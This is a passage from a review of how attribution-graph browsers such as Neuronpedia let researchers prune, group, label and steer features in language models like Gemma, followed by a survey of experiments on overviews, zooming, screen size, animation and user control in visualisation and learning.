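Pruning can also remove most of a mechanism that several features share. At a threshold of 0.85, the program would keep feature b, but if three features with influences of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 did the same job, it would keep only the strongest. The user could not group the three, because two would already be gone.

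Next, the program prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It recalculates the shares without the dropped nodes and multiplies each edge's share by the influence of the node it enters. It ranks the edges by this score and, by default, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up 98% of the total score. In the example, a is now the output's only input and the word is a's only input, so both edges stay. In real graphs, the default settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

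Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making graphs manageable. For one acronym prompt, they compared four settings:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph still accounts for, treating pruned nodes as errors. Raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.9 recovers a good deal but more than doubles the number of nodes to read. A user who wants to claim that the model takes only one route should still check the higher setting first.

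Some evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its activity or its direct edge to the output did. The result does not show where the user should cut off the ranking.

### Tracing back from "Austin"

With the threshold set, the user clicks the "Austin" node and reads the list of its strongest inputs. Clicking an input shows its own inputs, so the user can work backward one step at a time. In Gemma's graph, this leads from features that promote "Austin" to the Texas features and then to the word "Dallas".

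To find out what a feature stands for, the user opens it and reads the passages in which it was most active. The same pane lists the words the feature makes more or less likely to come next. For example, feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma (layers are the model's successive stages of processing) mainly makes the names of cities more likely. Neuronpedia's automatic label for it is "cities", while an older labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code.

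Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often promote one, so both kinds are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. When labeling these, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at which other features each one was connected to.

People can misread a feature even when the subject is simple. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could check each feature against every possible sum. From text examples alone, they had thought that one feature represented all sums ending in 5, but it represented only additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A user who labels a feature "Texas" cannot check the label against every possible case.

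### Pinning, grouping and labelling

The user pins a node by holding Ctrl or Cmd and clicking it, which adds it to the fourth pane. Holding G and clicking several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode. The user can then click below the supernode to label it.

Hanna and colleagues published a finished version of the Dallas graph with 26 pinned nodes. They set the pruning threshold to 0.6, which is stricter than the default. Seven nodes stand alone, including the output and the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The other 19 form five supernodes:

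| Supernode label | Features | Word on which they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |

The six Texas features are in six different layers. Many transcoders imitate one layer at a time, so the same idea can appear as a separate feature in each of several layers. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can contribute to many later layers, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes.

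Features can also be grouped when the difference between them doesn't matter for the prompt. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three. On another prompt, it might matter which of them was active.

A program has to work out the edges between supernodes from the edges between their members. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the edge is an average of the shares that the receiving features take from the sending group. Features that get most of their input from outside their own group count for more. Suppose one Texas feature gets 0.8 of its input from a group of Dallas features and the rest from elsewhere outside the Texas group. Another gets 0.3 from the Dallas group, 0.5 from the first Texas feature and 0.2 from elsewhere. Their weights are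 1 and 0.5, so the edge is:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.63

A plain average would give 0.55. The weighting keeps the connections within the Texas group from making Dallas look less important to it.

Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to group features automatically, but none produced all the groupings they needed. Hanna and colleagues call the grouping "highly manual". The person grouping the features also decides what to leave out. In their diagrams of arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues omit features that only recognise a maths problem, although the model needs them. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain.

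### Steering from the graph

Suppressing features can test the finished diagram. If Gemma first identifies the state and then names its capital, suppressing the Texas features should make it name a different capital, and suppressing the "capital" features should stop it from naming a capital at all.

Users can test this by clicking "Steer" and changing the strength of a node or supernode. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates three such changes:

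| Change | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Add a California feature that was not in the graph | Sacramento |

All three answers fit the hypothesis. Lin calls the results of suppressing the two supernodes pretty strong evidence, though not proof.

In a similar experiment, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4. They also raised the California features, which they had found in a graph for a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent.

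Ameisen and colleagues point out that in such experiments, suppressing a feature will nearly always affect the features it feeds directly, because the graph and the experiment rely on the same connections. The real test of the graph is whether the effect continues to later features and the answer. The Dallas results pass that test, since the answer changed.

The strength of the pushes is a bigger concern. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity to change an answer, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also usually tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Pushing the state features as hard as Hanna and colleagues did shows that these features can determine which capital Gemma names, but not how much Gemma normally depends on them. A stricter experiment would also push unrelated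 features equally hard and check that the answer stays the same.

### Where the controls come from

The browser combines ideas from all four views of how to show a large graph.

| Control | Closest view | How the browser differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph with a pruning threshold | Overview first, then filter | The program has already pruned the first picture |
| Examples for a selected feature | Details on demand, also from the first view | The examples come from other texts, not from the graph |
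| List of strongest inputs | Start from one node and expand | The output is the starting point, so the user needs no search term |
| Whole graph beside the selected node | Keep the detail in its surroundings | The two are in separate panes, and nothing is distorted |
| Pins, supernodes and labels | The author chooses what to show | The user becomes the author |
| Steering | Victor's explorable explanations | The user changes the model itself, not an author's description of it |

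Because pruning comes before tracing, the user cannot reach a pruned feature by following the inputs of "Austin", just as a search cannot find a node that a slider has already removed.

As users explore a graph that nobody has interpreted, they also create an interpretation of it. By the end of the session, they have a handful of labelled boxes, which they can share by copying the page's address. Anyone who opens the page can then change the threshold and look for what the original user missed.

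### Longer prompts, attention and CLT-Forge

Neuronpedia spreads the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) across the screen, so the graph of a long prompt becomes cramped. In August 2025, Lin added an "Expand" button for graphs of more than 16 tokens. The button spaces the tokens out and lets the user scroll sideways. Nodes are then easier to click, but the user no longer sees the whole graph at once. The same update added a larger model, Qwen3-4B, for prompts of up to 64 tokens, so even the expanded graphs covered only a few sentences.

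A more serious gap is that the original graphs show what information a language model's attention mechanism moves from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the model looked back at that word because it came after "Aunt".

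The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a new version of the Dallas graph, with triangles for attention features and circles for the rest. When the user selects a triangle, the browser lists the features that led the model to attend from one position to another. Some of these contribute in pairs, one feature at each position, so the user has to read a new kind of connection as well as more nodes.

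CLT-Forge is a separate project, mainly for training cross-layer transcoders, with its own graph browser. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) designed the browser to be simpler than Neuronpedia and easier for researchers to extend. It offers much the same controls, including feature examples, automatic explanations, and groups of features that the user can change together. Users can also add their own edges between groups, and the program calculates the effects in the background.

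CLT-Forge's graphs still don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. Draye and colleagues evaluate how accurately their transcoders imitate a model and how fast the transcoders train, but not whether people understand a graph better in their browser than on Neuronpedia.

### What the developers cannot yet trace

Users cannot trace a path back past an error node, because error nodes feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request that used scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block important paths in many other graphs too.

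The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out features that can matter because something has switched them off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The Jordan graph alone would give a user no sign that these features existed.

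Since each graph covers only one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues call them "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because the same idea may involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

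A user who wants to know whether Gemma handles other states the way it handles Texas therefore has to trace, group and label a new graph for each one. Hanna and colleagues did this for Dallas and Oakland, which covers two of the 50 states. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a pruned graph takes "considerable time and effort" to understand.

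## Does seeing the whole graph help?

Shneiderman's mantra is that designers should show the whole first, but Craft and Cairns found no study that had validated it. Experimenters have tested the related question of whether people do better when a view of the whole stays on screen while they work on a part. Most of these experiments used maps, text or trees.

### A display or a state of mind

The word "overview" can mean something on the screen or something in the user's head. *The notion of overview in information visualization* (Hornbæk and Hertzum, 2011) sorted the 1,391 sentences that contained the word in 60 papers published between 2000 and 2008. In 81 per cent, an overview was part of the interface, such as an inset map, and in 14 per cent it was the user's awareness of the data. The rest were unclear or used the word in some other sense. Most of the papers never defined the term, and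 nine relied on Shneiderman's mantra as their definition.

Hornbæk and Hertzum suspect that designers assume an overview display will make users aware of the whole graph, but it may not. A hairball shrunk to fit the corner of a screen shows the whole graph, but people learn little from it. Someone who zooms in and out of a well-labelled map may build up a good sense of the whole without an inset.

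The 60 papers also differ on how and when people acquire this awareness. In 67 sentences, users get it by looking at the display, while in 52 it takes them effort. In 32 sentences, they get it at the start of a task, as the mantra recommends, and in 31 they maintain it throughout. An experimenter can easily add or remove an inset, but has to test people's memory or understanding to find out whether the inset gave them an overview in the second sense.

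### An inset on two maps

Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002), in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces*, tested maps of two US states, with and without an inset, on 32 people. Everyone could pan and zoom, up to 20× magnification. The inset was a sixteenth the size of the main window and showed the whole state, with a box marking the region in view. Dragging or resizing the box moved the main map.

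On the map of Washington, the names of the 39 counties were readable from the start, city names became readable at five times magnification, and landmark names at ten times. On the map of Montana, all 806 labels became readable at seven times magnification, so the zoomed-out view gave people much less guidance than Washington's did.

Each person used one version with one map, then the other version with the other map. They did ten tasks on each, such as finding the city closest to a named town, or following a railway and naming the largest parks along it.

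| Result | Without the inset | With the inset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, Washington | 69 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Average time per task, Montana | 108 seconds | 106 seconds |
| People who preferred this version | 6 | 26 |

On the Washington map, tasks took 22 per cent longer with the inset. On the Montana map, the difference was too small to matter. Accuracy was about the same with and without the inset. The researchers had expected the inset to help people compare places and scan large areas, but it did not speed up either. One comparison task took about 114 seconds with the inset and 74 without it.

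Hornbæk and colleagues also tested memory by giving people an outline of the state and asking them to write in the places they remembered. People did better if they had worked without the inset on the Washington map, or with it on the Montana map. A second test, in which people picked out the cities that belonged to a county, did not confirm this pattern, so the evidence that an inset harms memory comes from one test on one map.

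Switching between windows may explain the lost time. People moved or resized the box in 55 per cent of the tasks where they had an inset, and those tasks took 20 per cent longer than the ones where they left it alone. But people who are already lost are probably more likely to turn to the inset, so harder tasks may have caused the switching. The box was also awkward to use because it measured only 13 by 10 pixels at full magnification. Distraction is a less likely explanation, because people who ignored the inset were about as fast as people who had none.

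The researchers think the inset was unnecessary on the Washington map because people could already tell where they were from the labels at each scale. This is a conjecture, since with only two maps they could not separate the effect of the labels from other differences between Washington and Montana.

Most people still wanted the inset, and nine said it helped them keep track of their position. That is a reasonable preference, even if the inset adds 15 seconds. Hornbæk and colleagues recommend an overview in most cases, but say designers could leave it out when time is short, the map has many cues and zooming is flexible. Many programs let users decide whether to show an overview, which Cockburn and colleagues take as a sign that designers doubt whether overviews suit every person and task.

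Earlier experiments had found more benefit from overviews. Beard and Walker found in 1990 that people moved around a tree of 280 words faster with an overview. In 2000, North and Shneiderman found that 18 people browsed population data 30 to 80 per cent faster with one. In both experiments, however, people without the overview had to use scrollbars. The overviews may have looked good because scrolling was clumsy, as was the level-by-level zoom in Schaffer and colleagues' telephone network. An overview helps people who have no other quick way to get around, but it may add little once they can zoom smoothly.

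### Understanding a paper and finding a fact in it

*Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2003) came closer to testing comprehension than the map experiment, in which participants did not have to explain anything. In the study, 20 computer science students read scientific papers of 8 to 14 pages on three displays. The first was an ordinary scrolling page. The second added a pane showing the whole paper in miniature, with readable section headings. The third was a fisheye display that shrank less important passages until the reader clicked on them.

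After reading a paper, the students wrote an essay about it from memory and answered six questions they had not known about in advance. One of the researchers graded the essays without knowing which display each student had used.

| Result | Scrolling page | With overview pane | Fisheye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay grade, from 0 to 4 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 1.95 |
| Surprise questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 4.20 | 4.58 | 3.42 |
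| Reading time | 44.4 minutes | 44.5 minutes | 37.4 minutes |

Students wrote better essays with the overview pane and did not read for longer. With the fisheye, they finished seven minutes sooner and wrote essays about as good as those written after using the scrolling page, but they remembered less when asked surprise questions about things they had not been told to look for.

Students took longer to answer specific questions with the overview pane than with the scrolling page (7.1 minutes per question against 5.9), and their answers were no better. They reached the right passage equally fast with both displays, but with the pane they more often went on exploring afterwards, and for longer. Many of these detours started with a click on the pane. Such exploring could be useful to someone looking for the unexpected in a graph, though the experiment did not test that.

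All but one of the students preferred the overview pane. Here preference agreed with comprehension but not with speed.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær could not tell from their records why the essays improved. They suggest that the pane helped students organise and remember the text. The pane also took up extra screen space, and its headings were part of the paper's content. A miniature without readable headings might not have helped.

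The fisheye results suggest a risk in hiding part of a graph. Students opened 90 per cent of the paper's sections, but they spent about 30 per cent less time on those the program had shrunk at first, even though nine of them disliked relying on its choices. Elmqvist and Fekete expect readers to notice a misleading cluster once they open it. If people treat graphs as these students treated papers, they may open the cluster but look at it only briefly.

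### Bigger screens

A larger screen would seem to remove much of the problem, because more of the whole fits beside the detail. Jakobsen and Hornbæk, in *Sizing Up Visualizations*, describe an early attempt by Baudisch and colleagues, who put a cardboard frame around a 17.3-inch monitor. The monitor showed the centre of a picture sharply, and a projector showed the surroundings on the frame at low resolution. Baudisch and colleagues found this better than both zooming and overview-plus-detail. Unlike a fisheye view, it doesn't move or squeeze the nodes.

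In a 2011 experiment, Jakobsen and Hornbæk gave 19 people street maps on displays of three sizes. The smallest had 0.17 million pixels, the medium 1.5 million, and the largest, made of six monitors, 13.8 million. The maps were the same size throughout, and even the largest display could show only a ninth of a map in full detail. People had to click on a target, find the most expensive of three houses, or follow a main road and click every overpass along it.

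| Comparison | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Overview-plus-detail | 7.9 seconds |
| Zooming | 9.6 seconds |
| Fisheye lens | 14.9 seconds |
| Small display | 15.1 seconds |
| Medium display | 8.6 seconds |
| Large display | 8.8 seconds |

Moving from the small display to the medium one saved a lot of time, but moving to the large one saved none. This contradicts earlier work, including an experiment by Ball and North in which 36 people were faster with nine monitors than with one. On the large display, Jakobsen and Hornbæk's participants zoomed and panned less but moved the mouse nearly twice as far as on the medium one.

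They also needed more time to spot the targets. The share of task time spent on this first search rose from 10 per cent on the medium display to 23 per cent on the large one with the fisheye lens, and from 7 to 17 per cent with zooming. It barely changed with overview-plus-detail, probably because people could find the targets in the inset's small view of the whole graph without searching six monitors.

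The inset had an unusual advantage, however, because a pulsing ring marked every target and stayed visible at all scales. A graph browser can mark nodes this way if the user has searched for them, but not if the user doesn't yet know that they matter.

Overview-plus-detail was faster than zooming overall only because of the task with the three houses, which took 9.1 seconds with the inset and 12.9 with zooming. It was no faster for finding a single target or following a road. The road task is the closest to tracing a path through a graph, but it was easier than tracing most paths because people followed one clearly visible road and never had to choose between branches.

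The fisheye lens did worst on the small display, where tasks took 24.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for overview-plus-detail. The lens had to magnify the map 27 times, which made it hard to aim. The results of *Pointing and beyond*, a 2007 experiment by Pietriga and colleagues on searching at several scales, also favoured overview-plus-detail, but their focus-plus-context display beat zooming. Jakobsen and Hornbæk point out that the magnification in that experiment was adjustable, from 2 to 12 times, while theirs was fixed. The best display may therefore depend on settings such as the magnification as well as on the task.

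### The cost of another look

*Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces* (Plumlee and Ware, 2006) presents a model that predicts when a second window is better than zooming for comparing two things.

In their task, a person is shown a sample group of coloured shapes and has to find the one identical group among six others. The groups are scattered over a large map, too far apart to see two of them in detail at once. A person with a zooming display looks at the sample, zooms out, zooms in on another group and compares it from memory. A person with two extra windows keeps one on the sample and moves the other from group to group. Both can see the whole map, so the model is a comparison of ways to see detail.

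The time for the task is:

T = S + V(B + D)

S is the time spent on setting up, V is the number of visits to a group, B is the time it takes to get there, and D is the time spent comparing once there. The number of visits depends on memory:

V = (2 + P)(M + n) / 2M

In this formula, n is the number of shapes in each group, M is how many shapes a person can hold in visual memory, and P is the average number of wrong groups the person checks before finding the right one. Psychologists have measured M at about 3. With six groups to search, P is 2.5, so V is 0.75(3 + n).

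Plumlee and Ware estimated the remaining values before running their experiment. With zooming, they expected getting oriented to take 2 seconds and each visit to take 6, with 5.2 for the journey and 0.8 for the comparison. With two windows, they expected a visit to take 0.9 seconds, because the journey is an eye movement of about 0.1 seconds. But they also expected the windows to require 27 seconds outside the visits: 20 to open and arrange them, 2 to get oriented, and 5 to move a window to the next group, at 2 seconds for each of the 2.5 wrong groups.

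| Prediction | Two shapes per group | Six shapes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, 0.75(3 + n) | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Time with zooming, 2 + 6V | 24.5 seconds | 42.5 seconds |
| Time with two windows, 27 + 0.9V | 30.4 seconds | 33.1 seconds |

The four extra shapes require three more visits, which add 18 seconds with zooming and less than 3 seconds with two windows. The two methods take equally long at about three and a half shapes.

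The formula for visits is exact only when n is a multiple of M. A person who can remember three shapes should need 4.5 visits for two shapes, the same as for three. The predicted times for two shapes are then 29 seconds with zooming and 31 with two windows, so zooming is still slightly faster.

Twenty people then did the task with groups of one to seven shapes. Zooming was faster with one or two shapes, using two windows was faster with five or seven, and there was no significant difference with three or four. This fits the prediction well, given that the researchers had guessed several of the values.

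People also made many more mistakes with zooming, which the model had not predicted. To be sure of a match with five or seven shapes, someone who can remember three should visit the matching group at least twice. People averaged 1.5 visits with five shapes and 1.7 with seven. They seem to have guessed to avoid zooming again, so their times make zooming look better than it was. In a second experiment, an eye tracker recorded ten people using two windows. They looked back and forth more often than the model required, as if checking one shape at a time to spare their memory, since another look took almost no effort.

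The point at which two windows become worthwhile also depends on the program. If it opened both windows in useful places, users wouldn't have to spend 20 seconds arranging them. Two windows would then take about 10 seconds even with two shapes per group, less than half the time zooming takes.

Node labels can help too. On some trials, people had to repeat a list of animals to themselves so that they could not describe the shapes in words. This slowed them down slightly when they were zooming, but made no significant difference when they used two windows. People who zoom apparently put some of what they see into words, which is easier with a node labelled "Texas" than with an unlabelled dot.

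### From maps and text to graphs

Hornbæk and colleagues argue that results from maps may apply to other kinds of data, because maps contain nested items, such as cities in counties, and connections, such as railways. They also say that maps are easier to interpret than abstract data because a map corresponds to a real place. In a node-link diagram, a layout program decides where each node goes, and two nodes may end up side by side without being linked. A reader who knows which part of the diagram is on screen may still not know how that part relates to the rest.

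Of the zooming experiments that Hornbæk and colleagues review, only the one by Schaffer and colleagues used a network diagram, and neither of its displays had a separate overview. An overview inset that helps people find a county on a map may be of little use when they are following edges through a dense, tangled graph.

Plumlee and Ware's model is the most likely of these results to hold for graphs, because the limit it describes comes from people's memory, not the map. They say their work could help a network analyst who compares small parts of a large network. For example, a reader might want to know whether two clusters are wired the same way. Two clusters of five nodes each contain more nodes than a person can hold in visual memory, even before counting links. For this task, a browser should show both clusters at once, whether or not it also shows the whole graph.

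The Washington map is a reasonable model for a graph whose clusters have meaningful names at every level. If readers can still see the names of neighbouring clusters after opening one, a separate inset may add little. A graph with unlabelled clusters is more like the Montana map, where the inset at least did no harm. Both comparisons are uncertain because it is unclear what made the two maps different.

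The better essays are the strongest evidence that an overview can help people understand something. But the papers already had sections and headings. A graph has no headings until a person or a program groups the nodes and names the groups, and a wrong name would be just as visible in the overview as a right one. The result therefore supports showing readers a good summary of the whole, but not several hundred unlabelled nodes in a corner of the screen.

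None of these experiments settles whether to start from an overview, as Shneiderman's mantra says, or from a search, as van Ham and Perer advise. In the experiments by Hornbæk and colleagues and by Plumlee and Ware, everyone saw the entire map at the start of each task, whichever display they used, so the researchers compared only what happened after that. To test the mantra, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same large graph and start one group from an overview and the other from a search box. Both groups would then need to answer questions about things they had not been asked to look for, because an overview should help most with those.

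## Does animation or control over a diagram improve learning?

In the experiments on overviews, the material stayed still and people only chose which part to look at. Designers can also make a diagram move, for example by lighting up the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin one step at a time, or let people pause, replay or rotate what they see. Researchers have tested both animation and user control, mostly with lessons on machines, natural processes and practical skills. Unlike most of the map experiments, these studies usually tested what people had learned.

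### When the moving picture contains more

*Animation* (Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt, 2002) reviewed the experiments comparing animation with still pictures and found little support for the idea that animation is better for teaching things that change over time. In many of the apparent successes, the animation gave students information that the still picture left out. In a lesson on speed, for example, one group watched dashed lines move at different rates, while the other got a table of distances, times and speeds. The animation group learned more, but a still drawing could also have shown the distances as lengths. In a lesson on the heart, only the animated diagram included the paths of the blood.

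The extra information can be hard to spot. Thompson and Riding taught Pythagoras's theorem by shearing and rotating the squares on the sides of a triangle. One group of pupils saw a still picture, another saw the main steps in turn, and a third saw continuous motion. The third group did best, but only that group could see the small movements between the steps, which the others had to infer.

In other experiments, the animated group also had a better way to study. Some let only that group control the display. In another, students who saw the animation also had to predict what a machine would do before they watched it run, which helps people learn even without animation. Later studies by the same researchers found that animation alone did not help students understand how a toilet cistern flushes.

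Animation can also speed up training without improving learning. In experiments by Palmiter and colleagues on computer instructions, people who learned from animation finished the training task sooner than people who studied text, but took longer on the test. A week later, the animation group's performance had declined, while the text group's had improved.

Tversky and colleagues accept that if motion conveys small steps more easily than still pictures do, that is reason enough to use it. A teacher choosing between two lessons may not care why one works better, but a designer needs to know, because they might otherwise animate a diagram when adding an arrow would have been enough.

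### Matching the subject and being readable

Tversky and colleagues propose two conditions for a good display. The first, the Congruence Principle, is that the display's structure should match the structure of the idea the learner is supposed to form. People think of a route as a series of turns, for instance, so a route map should make the turns clear and need not show the exact length of each road. The second, the Apprehension Principle, is that people must be able to perceive and understand the display accurately.

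Animation often fails the second condition because it moves too fast. Painters got the legs of galloping horses wrong for centuries, until photographs froze the motion. A learner can compare two still pictures side by side, but has to remember earlier parts of an animation while watching later ones. Beginners may also watch the wrong things. When Lowe gave beginners animated weather maps, they noticed whatever stood out visually and missed the causes of the weather.

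Animation can also fail the first condition, even when the subject moves. People often think of continuous motion as a series of separate steps, so a row of pictures may match their thinking better than a film.

### The average effect of animation

Later researchers combined the results of many experiments in meta-analyses. To compare results from different tests, they converted each one to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.37 is a difference of 3.7 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher-scoring group then scores higher than about 64 per cent of the other group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

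Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, and Berney and Bétrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, both found a modest average advantage for animation:

| | Höffler and Leutner | Berney and Bétrancourt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 76 | 140 |
| Average effect size | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Animation significantly better | 21 | 43 |
| Still pictures significantly better | 2 | 14 |
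| No significant difference | 53 | 83 |

Berney and Bétrancourt added 41 experiments to the earlier collection and left out those that used video, which may explain their lower average. A third meta-analysis, from 2019, covered 46 studies with 5,474 participants, and its average was also 0.23.

These averages do not fully answer Tversky and colleagues' criticism. Höffler and Leutner required the two versions of a lesson to have roughly the same content, but they included the experiment with the dashed lines and two on Newton's laws that Tversky and colleagues had rejected for unequal content. The five comparisons from these experiments have an average effect size of 0.89. They are too few of the 76 to produce the whole advantage, but they make it look larger.

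The effect also varies a great deal with the lesson:

| Type of lesson or test | Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a physical procedure | Höffler and Leutner | 5 | 1.06 |
| Learning facts | Höffler and Leutner | 40 | 0.44 |
| Solving problems | Höffler and Leutner | 31 | 0.24 |
| Animation shows the subject being taught | Höffler and Leutner | 59 | 0.40 |
| Animation is decorative | Höffler and Leutner | 17 | −0.05 |
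| No accompanying text | Berney and Bétrancourt | 14 | 0.88 |
| Spoken commentary | Berney and Bétrancourt | 28 | 0.34 |
| Written commentary | Berney and Bétrancourt | 58 | 0.11 |
| Pictures that resemble their subject | Berney and Bétrancourt | 91 | 0.25 |
| Abstract diagrams, graphs and maps | Berney and Bétrancourt | 26 | 0.01 |

The highest figures come from very few studies. Three of the five comparisons on physical procedures are about taking apart a machine gun, and the other two are about bandaging a hand. Six of the 14 comparisons without text, with effect sizes from 1.2 to 2.1, come from one paper by Kühl and colleagues.

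A plausible explanation for the difference between spoken and written commentary is that people have to look away from the moving picture to read a caption but can keep watching while they listen.

A re-analysis of one of the earlier meta-analyses suggested that animation is considerably better than static pictures when people must learn exactly how something changes. Bétrancourt, Ploetzner and Berney (2021) tested this in *When learning from animations is more successful than learning from static pictures* and found large effects. A student who has to know how a horse's legs move at a gallop should therefore learn better from an animation, while a picture is enough for one who only has to name the bones.

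### Pausing and replaying

If animation moves too fast, letting people stop and replay it should help. Tversky and colleagues thought control might be the key to making animation work, but noted that nobody had yet done the proper experiments.

Schwan and Riempp (2004), in *The cognitive benefits of interactive videos*, had people learn four nautical knots of varying difficulty from videos. People who could control the video needed about half as much practice to tie the knots as those who could only watch it. This is a useful gain in learning speed, but the experiment did not test whether people understood why a knot holds.

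An author can also slow a lesson by cutting it into short sections. *Reducing the transience effect of animations does not always lead to better performance* (2016) studied 103 ten-year-olds who learned complicated knots from videos or still pictures, in long or short sections. As the title indicates, reducing how much the children had to hold in memory did not always improve their performance.

Other experiments on control disagree. Berney and Bétrancourt list several in which control over the pace helped adults or children, and several in which it made no difference. In their own analysis, animation had its clearest advantage over still pictures when learners had no control:

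| Control over the animation | Comparisons | Advantage over still pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.31 |
| Play button only | 17 | 0.13 |
| Play and stop | 15 | 0.06 |
| Full control, including rewind | 12 | −0.12 |

This table does not establish that controls do harm, because each row compares animation with still pictures rather than people who had controls with people who did not, and the experiments in different rows taught different subjects. The last three averages are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The table is still evidence against assuming that a rewind button will fix an animation that people find hard to follow.

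### Choosing a view or just seeing it

People who can control an animation usually see different things from people who can't. Someone who replays the hardest part of a knot-tying demonstration sees that part more often, so the benefit could come from choosing what to watch or from the extra viewing.

Keehner, Hegarty and colleagues (2008), in *Spatial Reasoning With External Visualizations*, distinguished between these explanations. They asked people to draw the cross-section of a three-dimensional object, the shape that a cut through it would reveal. Only some participants could rotate a computer model of the object while they worked.

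In the first experiment, people who could rotate the model did better. In the second, each passive viewer saw the same rotations that an active participant had chosen, and the advantage disappeared. People differed greatly in how well they used the controls, and those who found useful views drew better cross-sections. In a third experiment, passive viewers who watched the best rotations did as well as people who used the controls effectively and better than those who used them badly.

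For this task, control helped only because it brought useful views to the screen. An author who already knows the best view can therefore show it to everyone, including people who would never have found it. This supports using an authored figure to explain a known result. This approach doesn't help someone exploring a graph that nobody has understood, because nobody knows yet which view is best.

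The result may not extend to pausing, because two people can benefit from the same view of an object but lose track at different moments while watching someone tie a knot. Schwan argues in *Do it yourself?* that a film can be designed only for how people's minds work in general, while interactive media let each person adapt the presentation to their own needs. To test this for pacing, an experimenter could show one learner a recording of the pauses and replays that another had chosen. If the learner who watched the recording did worse, choosing when to pause would matter in itself.

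### The mental work of using controls

Most explanations of these results rely on cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. Höffler and Leutner describe three kinds:

| Kind of load | Where it comes from | Example in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | How many parts of the subject a person must consider together | Dallas, Texas, "capital" and "Austin" all affect the answer |
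| Extraneous | How the material is presented | Remembering a feature's label after it scrolls off the screen |
| Germane | The effort of building lasting knowledge | Working out that the model first identifies the state |

All three kinds of load draw on the same limited memory. A designer cannot change the intrinsic load of a subject, but can reduce the extraneous load, which leaves more capacity for learning. Animation can do this by showing a movement that people would otherwise have to imagine. It can also add load, because each moment may disappear before people have finished processing it.

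Controls involve the same trade-off. A pause button lets someone catch up, but they have to notice they are lost, decide when to stop and remember what they were trying to find out. Schwan and Riempp expected interactive video to help only if people could use the controls intuitively, without extra mental effort. Most people know how to pause and rewind a video, but they are much less familiar with a graph browser that makes them hold one key to pin a node and another to group nodes.

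Novices are likely to gain less from such controls. According to Höffler and Leutner, people who already know a subject need less effort to follow a lesson on it, which leaves them more capacity to study a movement in detail. They also know which parts are worth replaying. A meteorologist might replay a weather map to watch one front meet another, while a beginner might replay the brightest patch of cloud. In a later experiment, Lowe found that control over the pace did not improve novices' comprehension.

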